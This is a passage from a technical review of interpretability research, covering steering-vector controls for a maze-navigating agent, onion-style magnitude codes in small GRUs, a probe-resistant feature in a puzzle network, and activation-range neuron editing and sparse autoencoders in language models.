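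However, Qwen followed the meaning more than the letters in this larger test and on a task about whether one sentence implies another. On a third task, which asked whether actions were bad, ok or good, the average over the four models favoured the meaning under all five reassignments. Vectors built the same way can therefore carry mainly meaning in one setting and mainly letters in another.

Gao and colleagues also located the part of the vector responsible for the letter effect. At the layer where they added the vector, they calculated which small changes in the activations would most favour one answer letter over another. Between 4 and 16 directions, depending on the model, captured most of these changes. The part of the steering vector along these directions had only 15.4% of its squared length but kept 96.3% of the letter effect, while the rest of the vector kept 1.0%.

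A random vector of the same length as the smaller part, also confined to the letter directions, had only about 4% of the full vector's letter effect, though it changed the answer probabilities by a similar amount overall. A vector's length is therefore a poor guide to what it controls, because most of that length can be irrelevant and an equally long vector can shift the model toward a different answer.

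### Controls for the Heist offset

The Heist author shuffled objects among the maze's arms, which is like reordering the rows of answers. But *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?* reports no tests with equal-size random vectors, offsets shuffled across channels, a multiplied layer, or recoloured or reordered objects.

Ordinary steering vectors worked less well than the offset in Heist, but this is only weak evidence that the offset is special, because the author may have built those vectors from unsuitable activations. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) steered three language models and varied only the text and word positions from which they took the activations. The average success rate ranged from 20% to 48% depending on this choice.

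The +4.8 offset in conv4a adds a vector of length 217. A random control of the same length could change each of the layer's 2,048 activations by either +4.8 or −4.8, but these changes would tend to cancel out when the next layer sums over many positions. A fairer control would choose one random sign per channel and use it at every position of that channel's map. Since +4.8 was the best value in a sweep, the random vectors should be tested over the same range of sizes.

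If many of these vectors also sent the agent to the green key, the offset would provide little evidence for a magnitude code, because almost any disturbance would have the same effect. If only the uniform offset worked, raising all the channels together would matter. This would fit a magnitude code but not establish one, because Llama's function vector was also selective without recreating a natural activation. Dividing 217 by the length of the natural change in conv4a when a green key replaces a blue one would also help. A ratio near 1 would make the offset much more convincing than a ratio like the 26 and 77 in the language models.

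**The same mean, shuffled across channels.** Shuffling a uniform offset does nothing, because its entries are all equal. This control needs an offset that varies between channels, such as the measured difference between the green and blue keys. Suppose that difference is (8, 2, −1, 3) in four channels:

| Offset | Values in the four channels | Mean | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured difference | (8, 2, −1, 3) | 3 | 78 |
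| Shuffled difference | (−1, 8, 3, 2) | 3 | 78 |
| Uniform offset | (3, 3, 3, 3) | 3 | 36 |

If all three offsets redirected the agent equally well, that would be good evidence that the agent responds to the average level across channels rather than the pattern, although the level could still represent progress instead of identity. If only the measured difference worked, the agent would depend on which channels rise and fall, as it would with a direction code. If only the uniform offset worked, it would probably be acting through a mechanism unrelated to how the network normally distinguishes the keys.

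Multiplying a whole layer's activations by one positive number keeps their direction, while adding a vector can change it. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (2024) applied learned multipliers to a few activation vectors in language models. On synthetic tasks, this worked about as well as adding steering vectors.

In Heist, multiplication would avoid the on-off effects that complicate the uniform offset. Since relu(kx) = k × relu(x) for positive k, multiplying a layer's values before its rectifier never switches a unit in that layer on or off. If the later layers had no biases, this would also multiply every action's score by k and leave the agent's most likely action unchanged. Multiplication can therefore change the most likely action only because later biases stay fixed while the signals grow or shrink. For example, if the scores for two actions are x and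 2x − 3, the first is higher at x = 2 and the second at x = 4.

With the illustrative levels used earlier for the offset (from −4 for the blue key to −1 for the gem), a simple magnitude code predicts that multiplying by 0.75 will select the green key, by 0.5 the red key and by 0.25 the gem. If the agent switched targets in this order wherever the objects were, that would be strong evidence that it uses level when the proportions stay fixed. If no value of k worked but the offset did, the offset would probably work by changing the proportions or by switching units on and off. Multiplication also changes how strongly the layer represents walls and floor, so a failure would count against the magnitude code only if the agent could still navigate.

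A useful test would paint the gem green and the green key yellow, then add +4.8 to conv4a as before. The offset would be selecting a colour if the agent went to the green gem, while shape would matter more if it went to the yellow key. This would be more useful than swapping the colours of two keys in the cross maze, which has the same effect as swapping their positions, as the author already did. Gao and colleagues checked that each model could follow the reassigned labels before interpreting its results, and the Heist test needs a similar check. The unedited agent should still take the blue key first, and it should reach each repainted object when that object is alone in the maze.

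Training new agents to collect red, then blue, then green would help to interpret both the offset and the channel levels. For each agent, the experimenter would look for the offset that most reliably diverts it from its first key. If that offset usually sent the agents to the blue key, which is now second, it would affect progress or priority. If they usually went to the green key, as the original agent did, colour would be the better explanation. Several agents are needed because the sign and size of the best offset could differ between trained networks.

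The test proposed earlier, which removes the blue key and keeps the same offset, can't show whether the offset hides the blue key or attracts the agent to green ones. Removing the green key instead would show which it is. Both tests keep the edit and change the situation, much as Shih and colleagues kept the edited state and changed the next move. The table shows which object the original agent should pursue first with the +4.8 offset in conv4a.

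| Objects in the maze | Offset imitates the next stage | Offset hides the blue key | Offset attracts the agent to green keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | Green key | Green key | Green key |
| Green key, red key, gem | Red key | Green key | Green key |
| Blue key, red key, gem | Red key | Red key | Blue key |

The published result covers only the first row, where all three explanations predict the same result. The other two rows need no retraining and no new kind of edit, so they would be the easiest place to start.

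## Recurrent networks that store a sequence at different scales

The best evidence that a network can store information in the magnitude of its activations comes from small recurrent networks. Csordás and colleagues trained them to memorise a short sequence of tokens and repeat it. In the smallest networks, each token has its own direction, and the magnitude of the token's contribution indicates its position in the sequence. Heist claims the reverse, that magnitude indicates which object is present.

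A recurrent network reads its input one token at a time and keeps a single list of activations, the hidden state, which it updates after each token. Here the network read between one and nine tokens, drawn at random from a set of 30, followed by a start signal. It then had to output the same tokens in order, receiving each token it produced as its next input. The hidden state therefore had to contain all the network's information about the sequence when the output began. Networks with 48 neurons repeated 95% of new sequences without a mistake, those with 64 neurons repeated 97%, and those with 128 to 1,024 neurons repeated nearly all of them.

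### How the update gate sets the scale

The networks belong to a type called GRU. For each neuron, a GRU computes an update gate z, which is a number between 0 and 1, and a candidate value u, which depends on the current token and the previous state. The neuron's new value is

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) × hₜ₋₁ + zₜ × uₜ

An open gate (z near 1) replaces the old value with the candidate, and a closed gate (z near 0) keeps the old value. After L tokens, the candidate from token j has the weight

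zⱼ × (1 − zⱼ₊₁) × ... × (1 − z_L)

The table compares a gate that closes gradually with one that stays half open. (It ignores the fact that each candidate also depends on the earlier state.)

| Token | Closing gate | Final weight | Constant gate | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.76 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the closing gate, each token has about a quarter the weight of the one before it. The constant gate also gives each position its own scale, but the last token has the largest, which would suit a network that has to repeat the sequence backwards.

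In networks with 64 neurons, all the gates close gradually and together, as in the second column. In networks with 1,024 neurons, individual gates close sharply at different times. A neuron whose gate is 1 for the first three tokens and 0 afterwards keeps only the third token's value. Groups of neurons that close at different times therefore give each position its own linear subspace, or set of directions, as expected under the linear representation hypothesis.

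### Reading the largest token first

Suppose a network has two neurons and two possible tokens, A with direction (1, 0) and B with direction (0, 1). It stores the first token in a sequence at scale 1 and the second at scale 0.1. It outputs the token whose direction has the larger component in the state. That token becomes the next input, and the network subtracts it at scale 1, which leaves the second token.

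| Sequence | Stored state | First output | State after subtraction | Second output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | (1, 0.1) | A | (0, 0.1) | B |
| B, A | (0.1, 1) | B | (0.1, 0) | A |
| A, A | (1.1, 0) | A | (0.1, 0) | A |
| B, B | (0, 1.1) | B | (0, 0.1) | B |

Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

The example also shows why a linear probe can't read the second token. The first neuron has the values 0, 0.1, 1 and 1.1 for the sequences BB, BA, AB and AA, so the second token alternates between B and A as the value rises. The second neuron adds no information because the two values always add up to 1.1, which puts the four sequences on a straight line. A probe that chooses between A and B by a weighted sum can switch its answer only once along this line, but it would need to switch three times.

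Peeling works reliably only if the smaller layers can't add up to more than the largest one. If each scale is γ times the previous one, all the later tokens together contribute at most γ + γ² + ... = γ / (1 − γ) times as much as the current one, which is less than 1 when γ is below 0.5. The researchers built a simplified model with γ = 0.4 that adds tokens while reading and subtracts them while writing. All five trained copies repeated every validation sequence correctly.

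At γ = 0.4, the ninth token has a scale of 0.00066. The trained GRUs used a 16-bit number format that represents values just below 1 in steps of about 0.004, so a single neuron with a value near 1 would lose a contribution that small. The GRUs still worked, and the researchers suggest this is because many neurons store the sequence redundantly. They don't know how long a sequence this code could hold.

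"Scale" here means how much of a token's direction is present in the state. The length of the whole state vector isn't enough to determine the order, because (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1) are equally long but point in different directions. Dividing each vector by its length preserves the order, since the larger component is still ten times the smaller one. A test that only compared whole-vector length with whole-vector direction would therefore classify this as a direction code and fail to detect how the network uses scale.

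The Heist agent could use a similar code, with a different direction for each object and a strength that reflects when to collect it. The agent would pursue the most strongly encoded object first. Collecting that object removes it from the picture, which would replace the subtraction and leave the next object strongest. Individual channels could then have different activation levels for different objects even though direction encoded identity. This is speculative, but it fits the fixed order in which the agent collects objects and the way activity disappears around collected ones. Copying activations between mazes with swapped keys, as proposed earlier, would help to test it.

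### Three hypotheses about the stored sequence

The researchers first hypothesized that each position has its own linear subspace. To test this, they kept the GRU's weights fixed, trained a rotation of its hidden state, and assigned each rotated axis to at most one position. They then copied the values along the axes for some positions from one run into another. If the hypothesis was correct, copying positions 1 and 3 from the sequence b, f, a, g into the state for k, d, m, c, for example, should make the network output b, d, a, c.

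The second hypothesis was that the network stores pairs of neighbouring tokens. This would suit a network that receives its own outputs, because it could look up the token it has just produced and output the other token in the pair. Repeated tokens would need another mechanism, since the same token could start two different pairs. The researchers tested this hypothesis by swapping the subspaces for the two pairs that contain the changed token.

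The gradual closing of the gates suggested the third hypothesis, the onion. Here the researchers replaced a token by adding a scaled difference:

sⱼ = gγʲ + βj + b

h′ = h + sⱼ × (E[new token] − E[old token])

E contains a learned vector for each token, separate from the GRU's own token vectors. The scale sⱼ depends on the position j, and g, γ, β and b each have one learned value per neuron. The multiplication is neuron by neuron. In the two-neuron example, changing the second token of the sequence A, B from B to A gives (1, 0.1) + 0.1 × (1, −1) = (1.1, 0), which is the state for A, A.

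The table gives the intervention accuracy for each network size, averaged over five trained networks.

| Intervention | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap subspaces for single tokens | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Swap subspaces for pairs | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Add a scaled token difference | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the single-token swaps often changed several positions at once, whereas the other two interventions changed one token. That difference can't explain the failure in small networks, though, because the pair swaps failed there too. The onion intervention also had fewer values to fit with 64 neurons, learning 2,176 compared with about 2,650 for the rotation and the assignment of axes together.

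As a control, the researchers fixed γ and β at 1 and trained the rest of the intervention. Accuracy reached only 21%. The scale could still rise by 1 from each position to the next, so the control keeps some information about position but removes the exponential decay that the closing gates should produce. That decay therefore seems to matter a great deal.

### Why decoding needs feedback

The failed swaps would be weak evidence if the method couldn't find subspaces in a small network. To check this, the researchers trained other GRUs that received a blank token at every output step instead of their own previous output. Without that feedback, the network can't use its last output token to identify the layer it should subtract. The table compares the two kinds of network at 64 neurons, using probes trained to recover the whole sequence from the hidden state.

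| Test | GRU trained with feedback | GRU trained without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the sequence | 97% | 100% |
| Swap subspaces for single tokens | 0% | 37% |
| Swap subspaces for pairs | 1% | 95% |
| Add a scaled token difference | 87% | 41% |
| Linear probe | 1% | 89% |
| Small non-linear network as probe | 4% | 95% |
| New GRU decoder without feedback | 25% | 98% |
| New GRU decoder with feedback | 98% | 100% |
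| Probe that subtracts each decoded token | 97% | 96% |

The second column shows that the swaps can find linear subspaces in a network of this size. It also shows that a lack of space can't be the whole reason small networks learn an onion, because the networks without feedback have the same 64 neurons and solve the task perfectly with a largely linear code. Csordás and colleagues point out that giving each of the 30 tokens a separate direction at each of nine positions takes 270 directions, far more than the state's 64 dimensions, while an onion needs only 30. Feedback makes the onion usable, and networks then seem to learn it more easily than a crowded linear code.

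In the networks with feedback, the successful decoders use each decoded token to work out the next. The GRU decoder without feedback also decodes one token at a time, but it recovers only 25% of sequences. Csordás and colleagues conclude that a decoder without such feedback can't decode an onion representation, which goes further than their results. The subtracting probe uses only the hidden state and gets 97%, so some non-linear function of the state recovers the sequence. A deep enough network could compute that function in one pass, even if the small ones they trained didn't learn it.

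### An intervention that works on both kinds of network

The onion intervention also succeeded 94% of the time in the largest networks, where the subspace swaps had a perfect score. If those networks store each position in its own subspace, why does an intervention designed for onion representations work?

Because the scale sⱼ can differ between neurons, each position can have what is practically a separate subspace, even though the formula has the form of an onion representation. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the learned scales are (1, 0.01) for the first position and (0.01, 1) for the second. Adding a scaled token difference then changes almost only the first neuron for the first position and almost only the second neuron for the second position. The researchers similarly explain that the formula can't exactly reproduce a gate that closes sharply, but neurons with different rates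 of decay can together come close.

So 94% accuracy in a large network doesn't show that the network uses an onion code, and 87% in a small one wouldn't show it on its own. The case for an onion code in the small networks depends on the linear swaps failing there but working in a control of the same size. The gates and probes support it too, although the subtracting probe has the same weakness as the intervention, because it scores almost equally well on the networks trained without feedback.

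Allowing more flexible interventions makes the problem worse. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined methods that match a network's internal states to the steps of a proposed algorithm, then test the match by swapping states between runs. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted non-linear maps can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, such maps achieved perfect accuracy on language models with random weights, even though those models couldn't do the task, which was to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names.

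Researchers may therefore miss an onion if they allow only linear maps, but allowing any map may let them find whatever they look for. The onion intervention is a reasonable compromise because its form is fixed in advance and it failed in some networks where it should have failed (41% for the small GRUs without feedback). If adding measured level differences redirected the Heist agent, researchers would likewise need to check whether the same procedure redirects an agent of the same size whose objects have separate directions.

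### Transformers and state-space models

Csordás and colleagues suspected that onion codes could also arise in transformers and state-space models, but tested neither. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) states that no pretrained large language model was known to use a non-linear representation of a variable in its computation. The September 2026 survey by Lee and colleagues lists circles and spirals in language models, but its only example of an onion code is still the GRU.

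A transformer has less need to store a sequence at different scales for a copying task, because its attention heads can attend to every earlier token. But a small transformer can still combine direction and scale in a similar way. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of three possible tokens, generated by a process with hidden states. For each earlier token, the attention head adds a vector whose direction depends on which of the three tokens it was. The vector's weight depends almost entirely on how far back the token is. In one of the trained transformers, each further step back multiplies the weight by about 0.55.

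This transformer uses the sum to estimate the hidden state of the process and predict the next token, which doesn't require recovering the sequence. The scales would also be poorly suited to peeling, because at a ratio of 0.55 the older tokens can together contribute 1.22 times as much as the newest one.

Vector length is also a possible explanation for how transformers track position when their input doesn't state it. Later tokens average over more earlier tokens, which tends to shorten their vectors, so length could indicate position. In *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) compared length with cosine similarity, which depends only on the directions of two vectors. They trained small transformers on four tasks, including reversing a string of digits, and measured how often closer tokens had more similar vectors.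 In every layer after the input, the average was between 76% and 99%, compared with about 50% by chance. Length was a worse guide to position in the trained networks, and in one example the order of lengths was reversed in the last layer. These measurements favour direction, although they don't show which signal the transformers use.

State-space models are closer to GRUs, because they compress the past into a state of fixed size. *Retrievit* (2026) found that models with state-space layers arrange the vectors for tokens that stand for positions along a spiral, with neighbouring positions next to each other. Transformers trained on the same task showed no such order. The spiral describes only the vectors for these tokens, not how the state stores a sequence of other tokens.

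*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) tested storage more directly in six related models that also have a fixed-size state. Two of them reproduced about 90% of 4,096 random tokens when given the correct previous token at each step. The researchers had switched off all changes to the state during copying, so these models must have found each token without removing the one before it from the state. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether they would learn an onion if they could update the state while copying. Leaving the updates on and comparing the subspace swaps with the onion intervention, as in the GRUs, could test this.

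### A hidden feature on a shared axis

BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* (2026) provided a small network containing a different code that linear probes can't read. The network predicts eight yes-or-no properties of a short text, such as whether it mentions a food. At one layer, seven of the properties have linear directions and one doesn't. Entrants had to find the exception and explain its geometry.

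Several entrants published solutions, and they identified the same property, which is whether the text mentions a country. Linear probes for it did no better than chance, while small non-linear ones were about 96% accurate. The entrants describe the geometry in slightly different ways, but the main idea fits on one axis. Suppose the activations along that axis have these values:

| Value | Food mentioned | Country mentioned |
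|---|---|---|
| −3 | No | No |
| −1 | No | Yes |
| 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No |

The sign encodes whether there is a food, and the distance from zero encodes whether there is a country. A linear probe can separate the top two rows from the bottom two, but not the middle two from the others. The next layer can recover the distance with two rectified neurons, since relu(x) + relu(−x) = |x|.

One solution found this pattern in a plane, with texts that have a country near the centre and the others farther out. Its author moved individual texts towards or away from the centre without changing their direction in the plane or any activity outside it. Moving texts without a country inwards changed the network's answer about countries in 82% of cases, and moving texts with a country outwards changed it in 99%. The network's other seven answers changed in at most 1.2% of cases. This is good evidence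 that the network uses distance from the centre to decide whether a text has a country.

The same analysis found that linear probes could still read the country property just before the layer's rectifier. Most of that signal was in 53 neurons whose values were almost always negative, so the rectifier set them to zero and only the distance code remained. The Heist activations were probably also read before the rectifier, so they too could mislead by containing a signal that the rectifier removes.

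BlueDot's puzzle statement doesn't explain how the network acquired this code, and the analyst expected that special training had produced it. Another entrant deliberately produced a similar effect by training a network to keep its predictions accurate while making a linear probe fail. The puzzle network may therefore provide little evidence about what ordinary training produces. Its distance code also represents only whether a text mentions any country, so a text about France and one about Japan can be equally far from the centre.

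## Language-model neurons with a different activation range for each concept

The Heist claim has a close counterpart in language models. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* that many neurons respond to several topics, with a different typical activation for each. To remove a topic from a model, they silenced a neuron only when its activation was typical of that topic. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measured how well single neurons separate concepts and whether SAE latents separate them better.

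### Attribution ranges

Haider and colleagues used film reviews, short messages expressing one of six emotions, news articles on four topics (AG News), and encyclopedia entries on 14 kinds of subject, such as companies (DBpedia). They ran these texts through versions of BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 with extra training to classify such texts, and through Llama-3.2-3B, with only a few examples in its prompt. They plotted each neuron's activations separately for each class of text.

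Most of the distributions were close to bell curves, often with different means for different classes. In one Llama neuron, science articles with an average activation were mostly about microchips. Science articles near the top of the neuron's range for that class also touched on business, and those near the bottom on sports or world affairs. (Another language model identified these themes from ten articles at each point.)

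If a neuron's activations for a class have mean μ and standard deviation σ, its attribution range for that class is

[μ − τσ, μ + τσ]

The researchers set τ to 2.5, so the range contains about 98.8% of the class's activations if they follow a bell curve exactly.

The overlap between classes is minimal in only some of the models, although the paper's abstract describes it as minimal. The table gives the shares of pairwise class comparisons with little overlap and with heavy overlap.

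| Model | DBpedia: under 25% overlap | DBpedia: over 75% overlap | Emotions: under 25% overlap | Emotions: over 75% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86% | 4% | 56% | 12% |
| GPT-2 | 67% | 9% | 22% | 26% |
| Llama | 27% | 24% | 4% | 42% |

The extra training probably explains part of the difference, because it rewarded BERT and GPT-2 for telling exactly these classes apart.

Other work also suggests that many neurons don't have a separate activation range for each concept. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) lists an earlier finding that the groups of concepts a neuron responds to overlap across its activation range. In image networks, *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) found that some activation ranges don't correspond to any specific concept. About 15% of the neurons it examined responded to related concepts at every activation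 level, which would be unexpected if each level had its own unrelated meaning.

### Silencing a neuron only within a range

To remove a topic, Haider and colleagues selected the neurons with the largest average absolute activations for that topic in a layer near the end of the model. In range masking, they set a selected neuron to zero only if its activation was inside the topic's attribution range. For comparison, they set the same neurons to zero regardless of their activations. Both edits were large, covering 50% of the layer's neurons in GPT-2 and 30% in Llama.

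The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model and dataset | Target class, whole neuron | Target class, range only | Other classes, whole neuron | Other classes, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG News | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, DBpedia | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama, AG News | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama, DBpedia | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

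Range masking removed the target class nearly as well and did less damage to the other classes. The edit was very specific in GPT-2 on DBpedia, but in Llama, removing one class still lowered accuracy on the others by 66 points. BERT's accuracy on DBpedia hardly changed with either method, although its confidence in the target class fell sharply.

Range masking also did less harm than silencing whole neurons to Llama's general ability to predict text, which the researchers measured by perplexity on Wikipedia articles (lower is better). Perplexity was 7.0 before any edit, about 8 with range masking, and between 11.6 and 12.8 with whole neurons silenced.

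### Scoring how well a neuron separates concepts

Fereidouni and colleagues wanted one number for how well a neuron's activations separate k concepts. Let f₁, ..., fₖ be the distributions of its activations for each concept, and let M be their average. The neuron's score is

D = √( [H(M) − (H(f₁) + ... + H(fₖ)) / k] / log₂ k )

H is the entropy of a distribution, which measures its uncertainty in bits. The numerator is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is zero if all the distributions are the same and log₂ k if none of them overlap, so D runs from 0 to 1. A layer's separability score is the average of D over its neurons.

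Suppose a neuron has only three activation levels. It is equally likely to be low or medium for nouns, and equally likely to be medium or high for verbs. M, the average of the two distributions, then has probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 and an entropy of 1.5 bits. Each concept's own distribution has an entropy of 1 bit, so the divergence is 0.5 and D is √0.5, or about 0.71. A neuron can therefore score 0.71 even when its two distributions overlap by half.

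The researchers compared neurons in Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, with the latents of SAEs trained on it. On DBpedia, the neurons scored 0.405. The latents scored 0.621 in an SAE with about 16,000 latents and 0.680 in one with about 65,000. The square of the score is the share of the information needed to identify the class that a neuron or latent supplies. Identifying one of 14 equally likely classes takes 3.81 bits. A neuron with a score of 0.405 supplies 0.62 bits, and a latent with a score of 0.680 supplies 1.76 bits, which is still less than half of what is needed.

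Part of the improvement could come from a scoring rule. Fereidouni and colleagues set D to 1 whenever all of a neuron's activations belong to one concept. This can happen often in an SAE, where most latents are inactive for most texts, but hardly ever in the model itself, where every neuron is active for every text. If 36% of the latents in the smaller SAE got a 1 under this rule and the rest averaged 0.405, the score would be 0.621. For the larger SAE, 46% would be enough to reach its score. Latents that respond to only one class do separate concepts, but not by activating at different levels for different concepts.

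### Attenuation by posterior probability

Fereidouni and colleagues also proposed an edit that is less abrupt than range masking. It estimates the probability that an activation x came from the target concept i, assuming that all concepts are equally common:

πᵢ(x) = fᵢ(x) / (f₁(x) + ... + fₖ(x))

If x is within 2.5 standard deviations of the target's mean, the edit multiplies it by 1 − πᵢ(x). Otherwise it leaves x alone.

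A neuron's activations might follow bell-shaped distributions for sports, business and science articles, with means of 2, 5 and 8 and a standard deviation of 1.5 each. To remove the business concept, range masking would set every activation between 1.25 and 8.75 to zero.

| Activation | Probability of business | After range masking | After attenuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (typical of sports) | 0.12 | 0 | 1.76 |
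| 5 (typical of business) | 0.79 | 0 | 1.07 |
| 6.5 (between business and science) | 0.50 | 0 | 3.28 |
| 8 (typical of science) | 0.12 | 0 | 7.05 |
| 9 | 0.03 | 9 | 9 |

Range masking also erases the typical activations for sports and science, because a range of 2.5 standard deviations on each side includes both means. Attenuation mostly preserves them. It also tends to keep activations closer to their natural values, whereas masking sets them to zero, which can be far outside a neuron's usual range. One Gemma neuron, for example, has activations between roughly 120 and 240 for all four news topics.

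The researchers measured precision as the drop in accuracy or confidence for the target concept minus the average drop for the other concepts. Four SAEs, five datasets and these two measures gave 40 comparisons. Attenuating SAE latents was more precise than attenuating Gemma's own neurons in 38 of them. Both exceptions involved parts of speech, in the SAE with about 16,000 latents and an average of 116 active at once.

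However, the advantage depends on the method. By the paper's figures, range masking was more precise on the latents in only 22 of the 40 comparisons, and silencing whole units in 19. In a second model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, attenuation was more precise on the latents in nine of ten comparisons, but it raised perplexity 11 to 79 times as much as it did on the neurons.

### Whether the model reads the ranges

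In range masking, the experimenters check whether an activation falls in a given range as part of their edit, so these results don't show that the model itself uses ranges to distinguish topics. A later layer could pick out a middle range, as the three-object example near the start showed.

Range masking shows that activation ranges can be used to tell topics apart, but the model may use something else. The method silences a selected neuron whenever its activation falls within that neuron's range for a topic, such as business. If each neuron's activations for a topic follow a bell curve, a business article falls within the business range at nearly 99% of the selected neurons and loses almost all of them, while a sports article loses fewer. The masking therefore acts as a crude detector of business articles. If a separate, perfect classifier silenced the whole layer for every business article,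 the model would fail on those articles and do as well as before on everything else, however it encoded topics.

A direction code also gives a single neuron different levels for different things, as the earlier example of overlapping directions showed. The next layer can combine many such neurons, so it does not need clear ranges in any of them. Suppose two topics' means differ by half a standard deviation in each neuron. A threshold halfway between the means of one neuron misclassifies 40% of texts. If the next layer adds up 100 such neurons, each with the same topic higher, and the neurons vary independently, the means of the sum differ by five standard deviations and the error rate falls to 0.6%. Adding up the neurons reads a direction, even though each neuron has a different level for each topic.

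Haider and colleagues compared range masking with steering along a direction, using Llama and the four news topics. Their steering vector was the target topic's average activations minus those of the other topics, and they subtracted twice this vector. They computed it either from the average over all the words of a text or from the last word alone. For range masking, they used a narrower range here (τ = 1) but applied it to every neuron. The table averages their results over the four topics.

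| Edit | Accuracy on target topic | Accuracy on other topics | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, vector from all words | −75.0 points | −13.8 points | +1.1 |
| Steering, vector from last word | −98.5 points | −24.4 points | +4.1 |
| Last-word steering, only within the target's range | −97.5 points | −25.9 points | +1.3 |
| Range masking | −93.1 points | −30.1 points | +0.6 |

The all-words vector lowered one topic's accuracy by only 3 points, and Haider and colleagues concluded that this topic has no clear steering direction. But the last-word vector lowered the same topic's accuracy by 94 points and the others' by less than 3, so a suitable direction did exist. Overall, steering along a direction spared the other topics at least as well as range masking, whose advantage was in perplexity.

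A better test would move activations from one range to another instead of silencing them. Shifting every neuron from its sports mean to its business mean adds the difference between the two average vectors, which is again ordinary steering, so both explanations would predict the same change of topic. Their predictions differ if the shift goes slightly past the business means. A layer that uses a direction should then favour business over sports even more strongly, while one that uses ranges should start to lose the business signal. The shift would have to stay within values that real texts produce and occur early enough for later layers to respond to the ranges.

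The comparison with Heist is also limited because a topic or a part of speech is a class, not an individual object. Articles about two different companies, for example, belong to the same DBpedia class. The researchers also recorded GPT-2's and Llama's activations just before the model named the class, so the neurons may represent the upcoming answer as much as the subject of the text, just as some steering vectors encoded an answer's letter. Haider and colleagues' tests on individual words, such as "he" and "she", are closer to tests of identity, although the model was about to produce these words too. Range masking removed "she" slightly more completely than silencing whole neurons did, and lowered the other pronouns' scores by 15 points instead of 21.

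### Fewer activations changed

An edit that acts only within a range changes fewer activations, so it should have fewer side effects even if the ranges mean nothing to the model. The size of this difference depends on how far apart the concepts are. If another topic has the same spread as the target, the share of its activations inside the target's range of 2.5 standard deviations is:

| Distance between the two means | Share of the other topic's activations that range masking changes |
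|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 93% |
| 2 standard deviations | 69% |
| 3 standard deviations | 31% |
| 4 standard deviations | 7% |

Silencing whole neurons changes 100% in every case. Neither paper reports a control that matches the number of activations changed.

Haider and colleagues varied the width of the range, using GPT-2 and AG News. As τ rose from 0.3 to 2.4, accuracy fell from 90% to 61% on the target but only from 95% to 93% on the other topics. Widening the range further, to 4.5, lowered accuracy by another 2 points on the target and 5 points on the other topics. These results are useful for choosing τ, but they don't distinguish between the two explanations. A range of 2.4 standard deviations already covers nearly all of the target's activations, so widening it can affect little except the other topics.

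Their results for emotions in GPT-2 suggest that the number of changes matters a lot. When 20% of the neurons were silenced completely, the target emotion lost 57 points and the others lost 6.0. With range masking in 50% of the neurons, the target lost 74 points and the others lost 7.6. In both cases the target lost about 9.6 points for each point the others lost, so silencing fewer neurons was about as precise as using ranges. The comparison isn't carefully matched, though, and range masking did better when both edits used 20% of the neurons, with the other emotions losing 4.5 points.

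A matched control would silence as many neurons in each text as range masking does, but choose them at random from the same selected neurons. If the model did equally well on the other topics, the ranges would matter only because they determine how many neurons to silence. The control should also match the total size of the changes, because silencing a neuron with an activation of 200 is a bigger change than silencing one with an activation of 2.

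The comparison between neurons and latents has a related problem, because attenuation is a much weaker edit on neurons. When 14 distributions overlap almost completely, the probability of any one class is about 1/14, so attenuation reduces the activation by only 7%. On DBpedia, the target class lost 12.6 points when attenuation was applied to Gemma's neurons and 41.1 points when it was applied to the latents of the larger SAE that scored 0.680. The other classes lost almost the same amount in both cases, 1.3 points with the neurons and 1.2 with the latents. The latents' higher precision therefore came entirely from a stronger effect on the target. Strengthening the edit on the neurons until the target also lost 41 points would show how much more the other classes lose.

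### Comparison with the Heist autoencoders

*How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?* found that training SAEs did not produce a separate latent for each object, and that the latents kept the channels' pattern of shared levels. Fereidouni and colleagues' SAEs reduced sharing but did not eliminate it. About 38% of the 80 most active neurons for each of four parts of speech were common to all four, compared with about 18% for SAE latents. Haider and colleagues found that range masking also helped on latents. In an SAE with about 65,000 latents, it cut the damage to other DBpedia classes from 17.5 points to 9.8. Latents with different levels for different concepts therefore also occur outside Heist.

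The language-model results strengthen the suspicion that the Heist SAEs weren't sparse enough. Among SAEs of equal width, those with fewer active latents separated the DBpedia classes better. With about 16,000 latents, the score was 0.543 when an average of 285 were active and 0.621 when 116 were. With about 65,000, it was 0.644 for 197 active latents and 0.680 for 93. An SAE with many active latents is closer to the original neurons. The number active in the Heist SAEs is unknown. The Heist SAEs were also narrower, with four latents per channel versus about 7 and 28 per neuron in Gemma.

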